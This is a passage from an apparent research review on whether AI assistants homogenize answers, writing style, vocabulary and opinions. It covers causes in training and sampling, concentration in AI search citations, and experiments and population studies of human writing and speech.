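Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could have distorted the comparison. But answers from a single model were still more alike than different people's when the researchers measured overlapping strings of letters instead of embeddings, and cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed that gap. They did not repeat these checks for pairs of different models, so the 0.750 for those pairs is less certain. The study left out closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett also found models' answers to standard creativity tests to be much more alike than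 people's.

It is unclear whether the problem is getting worse. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the range of information in models' answers was generally increasing, though it remained narrower than in web search results. But larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones, and Davey and colleagues found a bigger gap between models and people in languages that the models translated into well.

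### Shared training text

Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Rios-Sialer's account of how variety disappears starts with gaps in that collection, since a model can learn little about what people rarely wrote down. Sourati and colleagues argue that models also reproduce the dominant patterns in the text. If several developers collect much the same text, their base models will tend to learn the same patterns, even if the companies have no contact.

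Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by having three base models complete metaphors on five topics. With a plain prompt, the metaphors for time varied and included a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start, so that the text looked like an assistant's reply. Llama 3.1 now compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. For two other topics, the most common metaphor was the same in all three models, with doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge.

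Base models can therefore produce a wide range of answers, but their range is already narrow when the text looks like an assistant's. This narrowness may not come from human writing, because recent training text includes many replies by earlier chatbots, and a base model may have learned from those what an assistant typically says. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other models, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this could be because it was trained on more of these replies. However, the models also converged when the prompt contained three well-known metaphors instead of the assistant's greeting.

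A metaphor's frequency in the training text does not fully explain the results either. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues could not predict from frequency alone which answers the models would converge on.

### Preference training and familiar wording

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages. They usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then moves it towards answers that human or AI judges rate higher. To stop the model from changing too much, developers often include a penalty for leaving the starting model, so training aims for the highest value of

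average reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in calibrated recommendation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution, in which every answer has

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β).

If two answers have the same reward, training multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio does not change. Training with a perfectly fair judge would therefore make bad answers rarer without reducing the variety among equally good ones.

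Small errors by the judge can still have a large effect. Suppose one answer starts at 60% and an equally good one at 40%. If β is 0.1 and the judge mistakenly scores the first answer 0.1 higher, the split becomes 80 to 20. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that the scores from reward models, which are used to score answers during training, matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality. Some of that drop is unavoidable because there is less real difference to detect.

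Random errors would favour different answers on different questions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges also have a consistent bias towards typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar, and that text that is easy to process can seem truer and better. Zhang and colleagues use the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of typicality and write the reward, apart from noise, as

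reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability).

Here α is the weight that judges give to typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the new probability adds a factor of exp(α × ln(starting probability)/β), which is the starting probability raised to the power α/β. The result is

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

If α is twice β, the power is 3. The two equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and cubing these gives 0.216 and 0.064. Dividing each by their total of 0.28 gives new probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The chance that two users get the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities, the same formula as the HHI, and it rises from 0.52 to 0.65. With a power of 10, the first answer's probability would reach 98%. If both answers had started at 50%, they would have stayed at 50% with any power.

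Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

These estimates support the direction of the bias more than its size. Typical text may be clearer, which would be a good reason to find it helpful, and correctness ratings do not capture clarity. The estimates also use typicality per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, so 0.57 cannot be put straight into the exponent to calculate how much a particular assistant's answers have narrowed.

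Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse". A weak penalty makes it more likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a judge marks answers only as valid or invalid, a very small β can push a model towards a smaller and smaller set of valid answers. Mode collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models gave more varied answers than the data they were supposed to match.

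### Where models lose their variety

If biased judges were the main cause, most of the loss of variety should happen during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data and the model from each training stage. The table shows changes in the variety of meaning in Olmo 3's answers, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

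| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came during instruction tuning. Think was trained on answers from only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a broader mix of sources, including several of OpenAI's models. This may explain why Think lost more variety at that stage. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned version of Think and regained some variety, which suggests that different examples can partly reverse the loss.

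Imitation could also explain why different companies' assistants give similar answers, since a model trained on another model's answers can learn to repeat the answers that model gives most often. *Artificial Hivemind* lists contamination by AI-generated text as a possible cause but does not test it.

The Olmo results do not rule out biased judges as a cause, because the models that supplied the examples were finished assistants, and any bias in their preference training could have passed to Olmo through those examples. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in creative writing, but an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the two narrower versions.

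Fortier and colleagues similarly found that answers from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another model family, were already very similar after instruction tuning, and that later stages added little. To test whether the examples create favourite comparisons or only reveal them, they trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about topics outside the test. None of this training data used the model's favourite comparisons, but the model still had a clear favourite for four of the five topics.

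Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic. If it was the one the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, compared with 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt comparisons with food. When the added metaphor described time as a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of answers. It did adopt implausible metaphors after five to seven copies, so examples can make a new metaphor common if they repeat it enough. Commercial training sets are far larger and may contain many near-copies of the same answer.

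These findings fit the formula, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 only strengthens existing preferences. The base model would determine which answers are most likely, and later training would determine how often they appear. But Fortier and colleagues also found that the most common metaphor in the base version of Llama was not always the most common in the finished assistant. A power above 1 can't change the order of equally good answers, so typicality bias alone can't explain this change. The examples or judgements of quality must also have had an effect.

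The explanations matter mainly because they suggest different changes for developers to make. If the main problem is judges' bias, better judges would help. If it is the examples, developers could draw them from more sources, as the Olmo results suggest. Fortier and colleagues doubt that either change would be enough, because the favourites are already present before either stage. Their evidence comes mostly from metaphors and small models, so it is a weak basis for ruling out changes to how large commercial assistants are trained.

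### Default settings and a few models

The system's settings can narrow answers further after training. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the system draws one according to those probabilities. The temperature setting raises each probability to the power 1/temperature before the draw. Suppose the two answers from the earlier example differ by one token and now have probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. A temperature of 0.5 squares these, which gives 0.92 and 0.08 after dividing by the total.

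Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. At 0.9, the system keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 90%. The first answer reaches 90% on its own, so every user would get it, even though the base model preferred it only 60 to 40.

Settings do not seem to be the main reason answers are similar. *Artificial Hivemind* used a temperature of 1 for its main results, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a different rule for removing unlikely tokens, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may never have increased variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other settings or prompts. Turning off Olmo's reasoning did not restore variety either.

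The number of models that people use matters too. If everyone uses the same model, every pair of users has the higher similarity in the table from Davey and colleagues, 0.857. Otherwise,

average similarity = chance of sharing a model × 0.857 + chance of using different models × 0.750.

The chance that two random users share a model is the sum of the models' squared market shares (the HHI). With three models at 50%, 30% and 20%, that chance is 0.38, and the average similarity between users' answers is 0.79. If no two users shared a model, the average similarity would still be 0.75, compared with 0.657 for people. More competition between models like these would close only about half of the gap between users of a single model and people.

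In this calculation, every user sends the same prompt with no earlier conversation. Real users give assistants different background information, which some assistants remember, so the answers they receive may differ more than calculated here.

### Sources in AI search

Many assistants now search the web and cite what they find, so the similarity of their answers also depends on their sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared ordinary Google results with OpenAI's Search GPT and with AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Google listed nine or ten results for each query, while Search GPT cited a median of three sources. Wikipedia appeared in 81% of the ordinary result lists and 49% of Search GPT's answers. But because Search GPT cites so few sources, Wikipedia probably made up a larger share of them, roughly 16% compared with 9% of Google's results. This estimate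 assumes that each list or answer that included Wikipedia linked to it once, and it treats the median as an average.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how far each AI search engine's citations fell on a few websites.

| Engine | Share of citations going to the top 25 sites | Gini coefficient | Sites cited once or twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30% | 0.65 | 83% |
| Gemini | 28% | 0.60 | 72% |
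| Perplexity | 32% | 0.56 | 88% |
| Copilot | 16% | 0.49 | 87% |

All four engines relied heavily on a few sites but also cited many others once or twice. The table has no figures for ordinary search, so it does not show that AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search. It also measures concentration across many questions, not whether two people who ask the same question see the same sources. An engine that cites Wikipedia on both malaria and chess sends readers to the same site but to different pages.

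People who use different engines often see different sources. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,500 queries in which the sources retrieved by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had an average Jaccard similarity below 0.2. Some of these differences reflect who owns the engine. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 24% of citations in Wenxin, an assistant owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, went to Baidu's own sites, almost 14 times those sites' share on other platforms. ByteDance's Doubao favoured its owner's sites to a similar degree.

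Answers drawn from different sources can still be similar, because many websites repeat the same facts. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI engines tend to draw on the same few sources for niche subjects, where there may be little else to cite.

The bigger change may be in what people read. Ordinary search shows many people the same first page, but they can open different links. With AI search, they often read only the summary. *User First Intelligence* reports that people rarely click the sources in a summary. It also describes an audit of five AI systems in which Wikipedia was the most-cited site and had even more influence on the summaries' wording than on their citations. A varied list of citations may therefore add little variety to what people learn.

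### Recommendations from assistants

People also ask assistants what to read, watch or listen to. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on public datasets of people's tastes in books, films and music. They gave the models a list of what each person liked and asked for 50 recommendations. ChatGPT-4 matched or outperformed conventional recommenders and balanced variety with novelty. Both models did well for people with few recorded preferences.

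This is evidence that assistants don't always steer everyone to the same popular items. The study measured diversity by how much of the catalogue the models recommended across all users and how evenly they spread the recommendations, so a model that gave everyone the same list would have scored badly. But the researchers excluded suggestions outside the datasets. They also used models that are now old, and historical data can't show what people would have gone on to read or watch.

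The result also depends on whether the model has information about a user's tastes. If someone asks only for a good novel, the assistant may have nothing to distinguish them from other users, so everyone will get its most likely answers. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, leading models asked to write about a famous physicist named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. This resembles popularity bias in recommenders, but Einstein's advantage probably comes from how much people have written about him, not from how often users clicked on him.

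### When the same answer is right

Many questions have one correct answer that everyone should get, which is why Jain and colleagues sorted requests by type. This objection applies only weakly to *Artificial Hivemind*, which tested only open-ended questions. Such questions are also common. When its researchers used GPT-4o to sort a sample of real requests to GPT-4, about three-quarters of those it classified had more than one valid answer. The sample contained only short English requests, so the share may differ for other requests.

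The objection does apply to similarity scores that ignore the task. Jain and colleagues showed people 105 pairs of answers and asked whether each pair was meaningfully different. Ratings from language models given the differences that mattered for each task had correlations of at least 0.90 with the majority human judgment. The correlation for embeddings was 0.78 overall but only 0.43 for questions with a single correct answer. Two explanations that Mexico is the largest Spanish-speaking country can have different embeddings, although the user learns the same fact from both.

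Even correct answers can be needlessly alike. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although mathematicians know many other proofs. This does no harm to a student who asks once, but a class that relies on the assistant may never see another approach.

To estimate how much of the lost variety was wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their comparison using only correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from removing errors.

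That defence does not apply to contested questions about values. The Think version of Olmo lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes such questions, but its answers still often contradicted one another. The researchers could not tell whether the answers expressed different opinions in similar language or the model was simply inconsistent.

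## Measuring whether a society's writing is converging

In experiments, people who write with an assistant usually produce more similar texts than people who write alone. It is less clear whether the writing of whole populations has converged. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, style has become less varied on some websites, and words that language models use unusually often have become more common in news and speech. But none of the population studies below followed the same writers before and after they had an assistant, so other changes could explain part of these findings.

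### Five measures and what they miss

A common way to measure convergence is to turn each text into an embedding and average the similarity of all pairs. This detects similar content even when the wording differs, but it also responds to changes in what people write about. Suppose two texts on the same topic have an average similarity of 0.8 and two on different topics 0.6. If writers split evenly between two topics, the overall average is 0.70. If 90% of them choose the same topic, perhaps because of an election, the average rises to 0.76, even though nobody has changed how they write about either topic.

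Self-BLEU measures how much wording a set of texts shares. BLEU, a score from machine translation, reflects how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text against all the others and averages the results, so stock phrases raise it. It misses ideas that texts share but express in different words, such as "time is a river" and "the hours flow like water." It also tends to rise with the number of texts, because each phrase has more chances of a match, so researchers need to compare samples of the same size.

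Complexity scores capture style. They combine features such as how often a text repeats words and how far apart related words are in its sentences. If the variance of the scores falls, fewer texts are unusually simple or unusually elaborate, though two texts with the same score may have nothing else in common. The variance also mixes two kinds of variety:

total variance = average variance within each author's texts + variance between authors' averages.

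Only a fall in the variance between authors is homogenization. Total variance would also fall if bloggers all stopped alternating between chatty posts and formal essays but remained as different from one another as before.

Writing also contains clues to a person's age, politics and personality. Some researchers train software to guess these traits and check whether AI editing makes the guesses worse, which would suggest that groups had become harder to tell apart. But guesses can also get worse when editing shifts all the texts in the same direction. Suppose a program scores speeches for partisan language and labels any speech above 50 as Democratic. Democrats average 60 and Republicans average 40. If editing adds 15 points to every speech, the program will label most Republicans as Democrats, even though the gap between the parties is still 20 points. Retraining the program on edited speeches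 would show whether it could still tell the parties apart.

The simplest measure compares the frequency of words that models use unusually often, such as "delve", with what earlier trends would predict. An excess shows that people have adopted the words, either by pasting in AI text or by picking them up, but not that writers have become more alike. If a share p of writers use a word, two random writers have a 2p(1 − p) chance of differing in whether they use it. As the word spreads from 10% to 50% of writers, this chance rises from 18% to 50%, and it returns to 18% only when 90% use the word.

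In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared college application essays by 372,793 people from before and after language models became available. Vocabulary became more varied, but ideas became less varied, both within and between essays.

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) did not find convergence in about 62,000 English news articles from 2018 and 2024, perhaps because it measured vocabulary variety only within each article. The share of words typical of language models rose from 0.23% to 0.35%. Of the three measures of variety, one rose and two barely changed. If every journalist adopted the same rich vocabulary, these scores could rise while the articles became more alike.

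*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that many evaluations cannot detect convergence, which is a property of a group of texts, because they compare one AI-generated text with one human text. Comparing groups written entirely by people with groups written entirely by AI also misses how most people use an assistant, which is to edit or adapt what it gives them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites a finding that human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety of meaning as GPT-4's essays did, but this describes the extreme case in which people hand over their writing completely.

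### Experiments with writers

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, an influential early experiment on partial help, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Readers who did not know which writers had help rated the five-idea group's stories 8% more novel and 9% more useful (meaning suitable for the audience and for publication) than stories written alone. The writers who scored lowest on a separate word test of creativity improved the most.

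The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the others in its group from 0 to 100 by comparing its embedding with their average. Compared with stories people wrote alone, similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers had one AI idea available and 0.72 points higher when they had five. Among people who wrote alone, the most and least typical stories were 8.1 points apart, so the increase was about a tenth of that gap. Writers seem to have stayed close to GPT-4's suggestions, since their stories were about 5% more similar to an AI idea than those of people who had not seen one.

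Random assignment shows that access to the ideas caused the convergence. But each person wrote only one very short story, so the experiment could not show whether the effect would last. The effect also depended on which ideas the assistant offered. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, deliberately varied AI plots could preserve the diversity of people's stories.

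Reviews that combine many such experiments have also found convergence, but their estimates of its size differ. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results from 1,017 participants and found that diversity was 0.86 standard deviations lower with AI (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The finding held when the researchers left out any one study, but results varied between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

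*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) had more evidence, with 61 effects from 19 studies, and its model accounted for effects from the same study being related. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same question, reported an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted work would be more similar to its peers than a random unassisted work is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Publication bias did not explain the result.

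This average also hides differences between tasks. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer obvious solutions, so people may be more likely to accept the same suggestion. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, while all of the human ideas were.

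De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using AI, and that the effect occurs outside laboratories. Each finding rests on only a few studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that even a subtle effect may matter when many people use similar systems. Wider use would spread the effect to more texts, but it would make any two assisted texts more alike only if people also learned from one another's AI-influenced writing.

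Researchers need to measure the direction of change in people's writing as well as its size. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles, which changed both what they wrote and how they wrote it. Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions. Average similarity alone would not show whose writing changed, because it would rise just as much if Indians and Americans each moved halfway towards the other.

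### What rewriting does to style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest of these studies. It combined an experiment with observations of three websites over time, and analysed more than 880,000 texts. Nearly 780,000 of them came from the websites. The experiment used far fewer, but its results are easier to interpret.

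For the main test, the researchers chose 1,000 short stories from Reddit and 1,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. People wrote all of these texts before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 then rewrote each one, with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The researchers scored complexity by averaging five features, four about vocabulary and one about sentence structure. The table shows how much the variance of the scores changed.

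| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar improved | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Rewriting usually makes style more uniform, but not always. The paper gives the reduction in variance as 21–50%, and ten of the twelve changes in the table are statistically significant reductions. Gemini's 16% reduction is not significant, and Llama increased the variance when it improved the grammar of abstracts. Results for other kinds of text were also mixed. Gemini cut the variance of speeches in Congress by 58% when it rephrased them, but GPT-3.5 left the variance of student essays almost unchanged.

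The original texts were the same in every comparison, so changes in authors or topics cannot explain the reductions. A ceiling on the scores might explain part of them. For example, one feature is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which cannot exceed 1. If a model makes all texts less repetitive, their scores will cluster near that limit. The texts would still be more alike on that feature, but partly because their scores had little room to rise.

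The researchers also concluded that rewriting largely preserved meaning, since 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because embedding similarity can be high even between texts written independently. Doshi and Hauser also used embeddings from OpenAI, and stories by people who wrote alone had an average similarity of 0.83 to an AI idea they had never seen. The 87% figure also compares each text only with its own original, so it does not show whether different people's ideas became more alike.

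Sourati and colleagues trained software on original texts to guess traits that the writers had reported separately or that were on public record. On rewritten versions of the texts, its scores fell by about 0.06 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
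| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Most clues about the writers survived, except those to age. The errors also shifted in a consistent direction, with the software labelling more Republicans as Democrats and more young people as old after rewriting. That fits the earlier example, in which editing moves everyone the same way without closing the gap between groups. The researchers did not report retraining the software on rewritten texts, so the lower scores do not show how much information about the writers was lost.

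The researchers also report that rewriting erased some known links between words and personality, but some of these links hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but such a small difference is weak evidence that rewriting affected the link. The loss was clearer for negative emotion words, where the gap in use between men and women shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations.

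### From rewritten texts to whole websites

Rewriting every text shows what would happen if everyone used an assistant in the same way. When only some people use one, differences between assisted and unassisted texts can add to the variance. Suppose 20% of Reddit's writers had GPT-3.5 rephrase their stories. If the average complexity of those stories did not change, the variance across the site would fall by about 6%. But if rephrasing also raised their average complexity by about 0.6 standard deviations, the gap between assisted and unassisted stories would cancel out that fall. Total variance could therefore stay the same while assistants are first spreading, even as their users' writing became more alike.

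Sourati and colleagues calculated the variance in writing complexity for each month from January 2018. Their data ran until November 2024 for Reddit stories and arXiv abstracts, and until November 2023 for articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites. They used a statistical model to estimate the long-term trend, any sudden change at ChatGPT's release and any change in the trend afterwards. They also tested whether past variance and the share of AI-written texts together predicted later variance better than past variance alone.

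| Source | Variance before release | Change at release | Trend after release | AI share predicts later variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detected | Steeper fall | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Fall | Yes |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fall | Not significantly |

The trend turned downwards or fell more steeply on all three sites, as one would expect if assistants were making style more uniform. The size of the change is hard to judge because the unit of time is uncertain. The paper gives it as a month, which would make arXiv's extra decline only 0.03 over two years, compared with a sudden drop of 1.4 on Patch. If the unit is actually a day, which would fit the margins of error better, the extra decline is about 1.0.

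The sudden drop on Patch is also suspicious. Few local reporters could have changed how they wrote in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, so an effect of AI should have appeared gradually. Something else may have changed at about the same time, such as who contributed or what the sites published.

The prediction tests are weaker evidence than they seem. ChatGPT did not exist for 59 of the 83 months of Reddit and arXiv data, so most of the texts that the detection software flagged as AI-written in those months were presumably false alarms. The Reddit test also predicted each month's variance from the previous 20 months of both series. This meant estimating 41 numbers from 62 observations, and a model with so many parameters can easily fit accidental patterns.

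The detection software flags text that is easy to predict, and such text also tends to have a simpler vocabulary, which affects complexity scores. Sourati and colleagues reply that they compared the amount of predictable text with the variance of complexity, which are different quantities. This only reduces the problem, because a shift towards one standard style, whatever its cause, could affect both.

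Variance can also fall because different people are writing. Suppose half of a site's texts come from plain writers with a complexity score of 0.4 and half from elaborate writers with a score of 0.6. If plain writers leave until they produce only a fifth of the texts, the variance falls by 36%, although nobody has changed how they write. The model allows for a steady trend of this kind but not for one that speeds up after 2022. Patch and arXiv publish authors' names, so researchers could repeat the analysis with only people who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release.

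The arXiv abstracts may have become more alike because their topics did. They came from computational linguistics and computer vision, and many researchers in both fields turned to language models after 2022. Abstracts about similar experiments may have similar vocabulary and sentence structure even if no assistant helped write them. Comparing abstracts on the same topic from different years would test whether the change in topics explains the convergence.

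Changes in a site's rules can affect how similar its texts are. Editors may introduce templates, which would make texts more alike. Moderators may set a minimum length or delete stories that look AI-generated, and those deletions could hide convergence. Because these rules differ from site to site, they probably don't explain a decline in diversity on all three sites, but they could explain much of the decline on any one of them.

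AI probably contributed to the decline on Reddit and arXiv, because the experiment shows that it can have this effect and the timing fits. The series cannot show how much it contributed, and the evidence that it contributed on Patch is weaker. The researchers describe the relationship on all three sites as an association.

### Favoured words in 34 languages

Researchers can use word counts to look for AI's influence in many languages besides English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each sentence and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings but only 16 of the human ones. The model favoured verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

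Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while that of words the model and people used equally often fell by 4.5%. The overused words' frequency rose by 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese.

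The collection of news sources also changed from year to year, and Juzek could not adjust for this because the data do not include the source of each sentence. If a collection gained business websites, for example, words such as "innovative" would become more common even if no journalist changed style. The comparison words help to rule out a general change in vocabulary, but not a change that mainly affects the kind of words models tend to use.

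The results are therefore good evidence that the words spread in many languages, but weaker evidence that AI caused each increase. Juzek also warns that the results do not show that languages are becoming more similar overall. Assistants also differ in which words they favour. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of overused words correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Haiku but only 0.46 with Gemini's, so people who pick up words from different assistants may not end up with the same vocabulary.

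### From writing to speech

Spontaneous speech can show whether people adopt these words themselves, because nobody can paste AI text into a conversation. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words such as "significant" were becoming more common in both abstracts and talks at machine-learning conferences. But speakers often prepare their talks, perhaps with an assistant's help.

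For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected podcasts to study unscripted speech. They used software to remove monologues and conversations that sounded scripted, which left 824,634 episodes. They then estimated how common a word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, a method called synthetic control.

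Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was only 9% in a general sample of podcasts, and use in sports podcasts fell slightly. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates and found no similar rise, so a long-running trend probably doesn't explain the result.

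"Delve" later fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the general sample. By then, people had begun to recognize it as a sign of AI, and newer GPT models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" remained more common than expected. Words the models avoid did not become rarer, so speakers seem to have added words to their vocabulary without giving up others.

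Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether people pick up an assistant's words. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its choice of words.

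The experiment shows how assistants could make people's speech converge, but not that they do. Participants moved towards whichever word their chatbot used, so people whose chatbots used "mug" came to differ from those whose chatbots used "cup". Convergence across a society would require most people's assistants to use the same words. The test also took place within minutes, so it cannot show how long the habit lasts.

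### A study that could settle the question

A stronger study would use a fixed panel of writers, so that people joining or leaving a website could not produce the result. Researchers might recruit 2,000 people who rarely use assistants, collect their writing for six months, and then give them access in several waves on randomly chosen dates. During the rollout, people with access and people still waiting would live through the same elections and changes in fashion. The researchers would also have to check whether one group dropped out more often than the other.

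As with changes to social media feeds, effects could spread from one group to the other, so the researchers should assign dates to whole newsrooms, classes or online communities. They would also need to log what the assistant suggested and what people kept. Some members of the waiting groups would use another assistant, so the researchers would need records or regular reports of that use. Without them, a small difference between the groups could mean either that assistants have little effect or that nearly everybody was using one.

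Each month, the participants would submit their ordinary writing and answer the same questions, to keep the topics constant. They would answer some of these questions under supervision, without an assistant. If only assisted texts became more alike, the convergence would last only as long as people used the assistant. If the supervised answers became more alike too, people's own writing would have changed.

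The main measure should be the difference between people:

between-person difference = average distance between texts by different writers − average distance between texts by the same writer.

The distance between two texts could be 1 minus their embedding similarity, calculated separately for wording and style. Subtracting the distance between texts by the same writer from the distance between texts by different writers removes the variety that each person would show anyway. Suppose the remaining difference falls from 0.08 to 0.05 among writers with access and from 0.08 to 0.07 among those still waiting. Access would then have reduced it by an extra 0.02, a quarter of its original size. Comparing only people in the same wave would keep a gap between users and non-users from hiding convergence among users.

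A panel of 2,000 people has nearly two million pairs, but each person belongs to 1,999 of them. Treating every pair as separate evidence would make the margin of error too small, so chance differences would look certain. The calculation should instead treat each newsroom, class or community as one unit, so the study would need many of them.

Detailed records make it possible to detect convergence, as research on chess shows. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, Riedl and Bogert examined 52,000 players and found that AI feedback improved individual performance while players converged on similar opening moves. A company that builds an assistant into its email service or word processor could collect comparable records of writing, with users' consent, and give different groups access to the assistant on different dates. Outside researchers would need access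 to every group's results to prevent the company from publishing selectively.

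## Measuring whether assistants make opinions converge

Several experiments have shown that an assistant with a slant can persuade people, shifting their average opinion after a single writing task. But opinions converge only if people end up closer to one another, and researchers rarely report whether that happened in these experiments. The best evidence of convergence so far comes from the text people produce with an assistant, which may not match what they believe.

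### How persuasion differs from convergence

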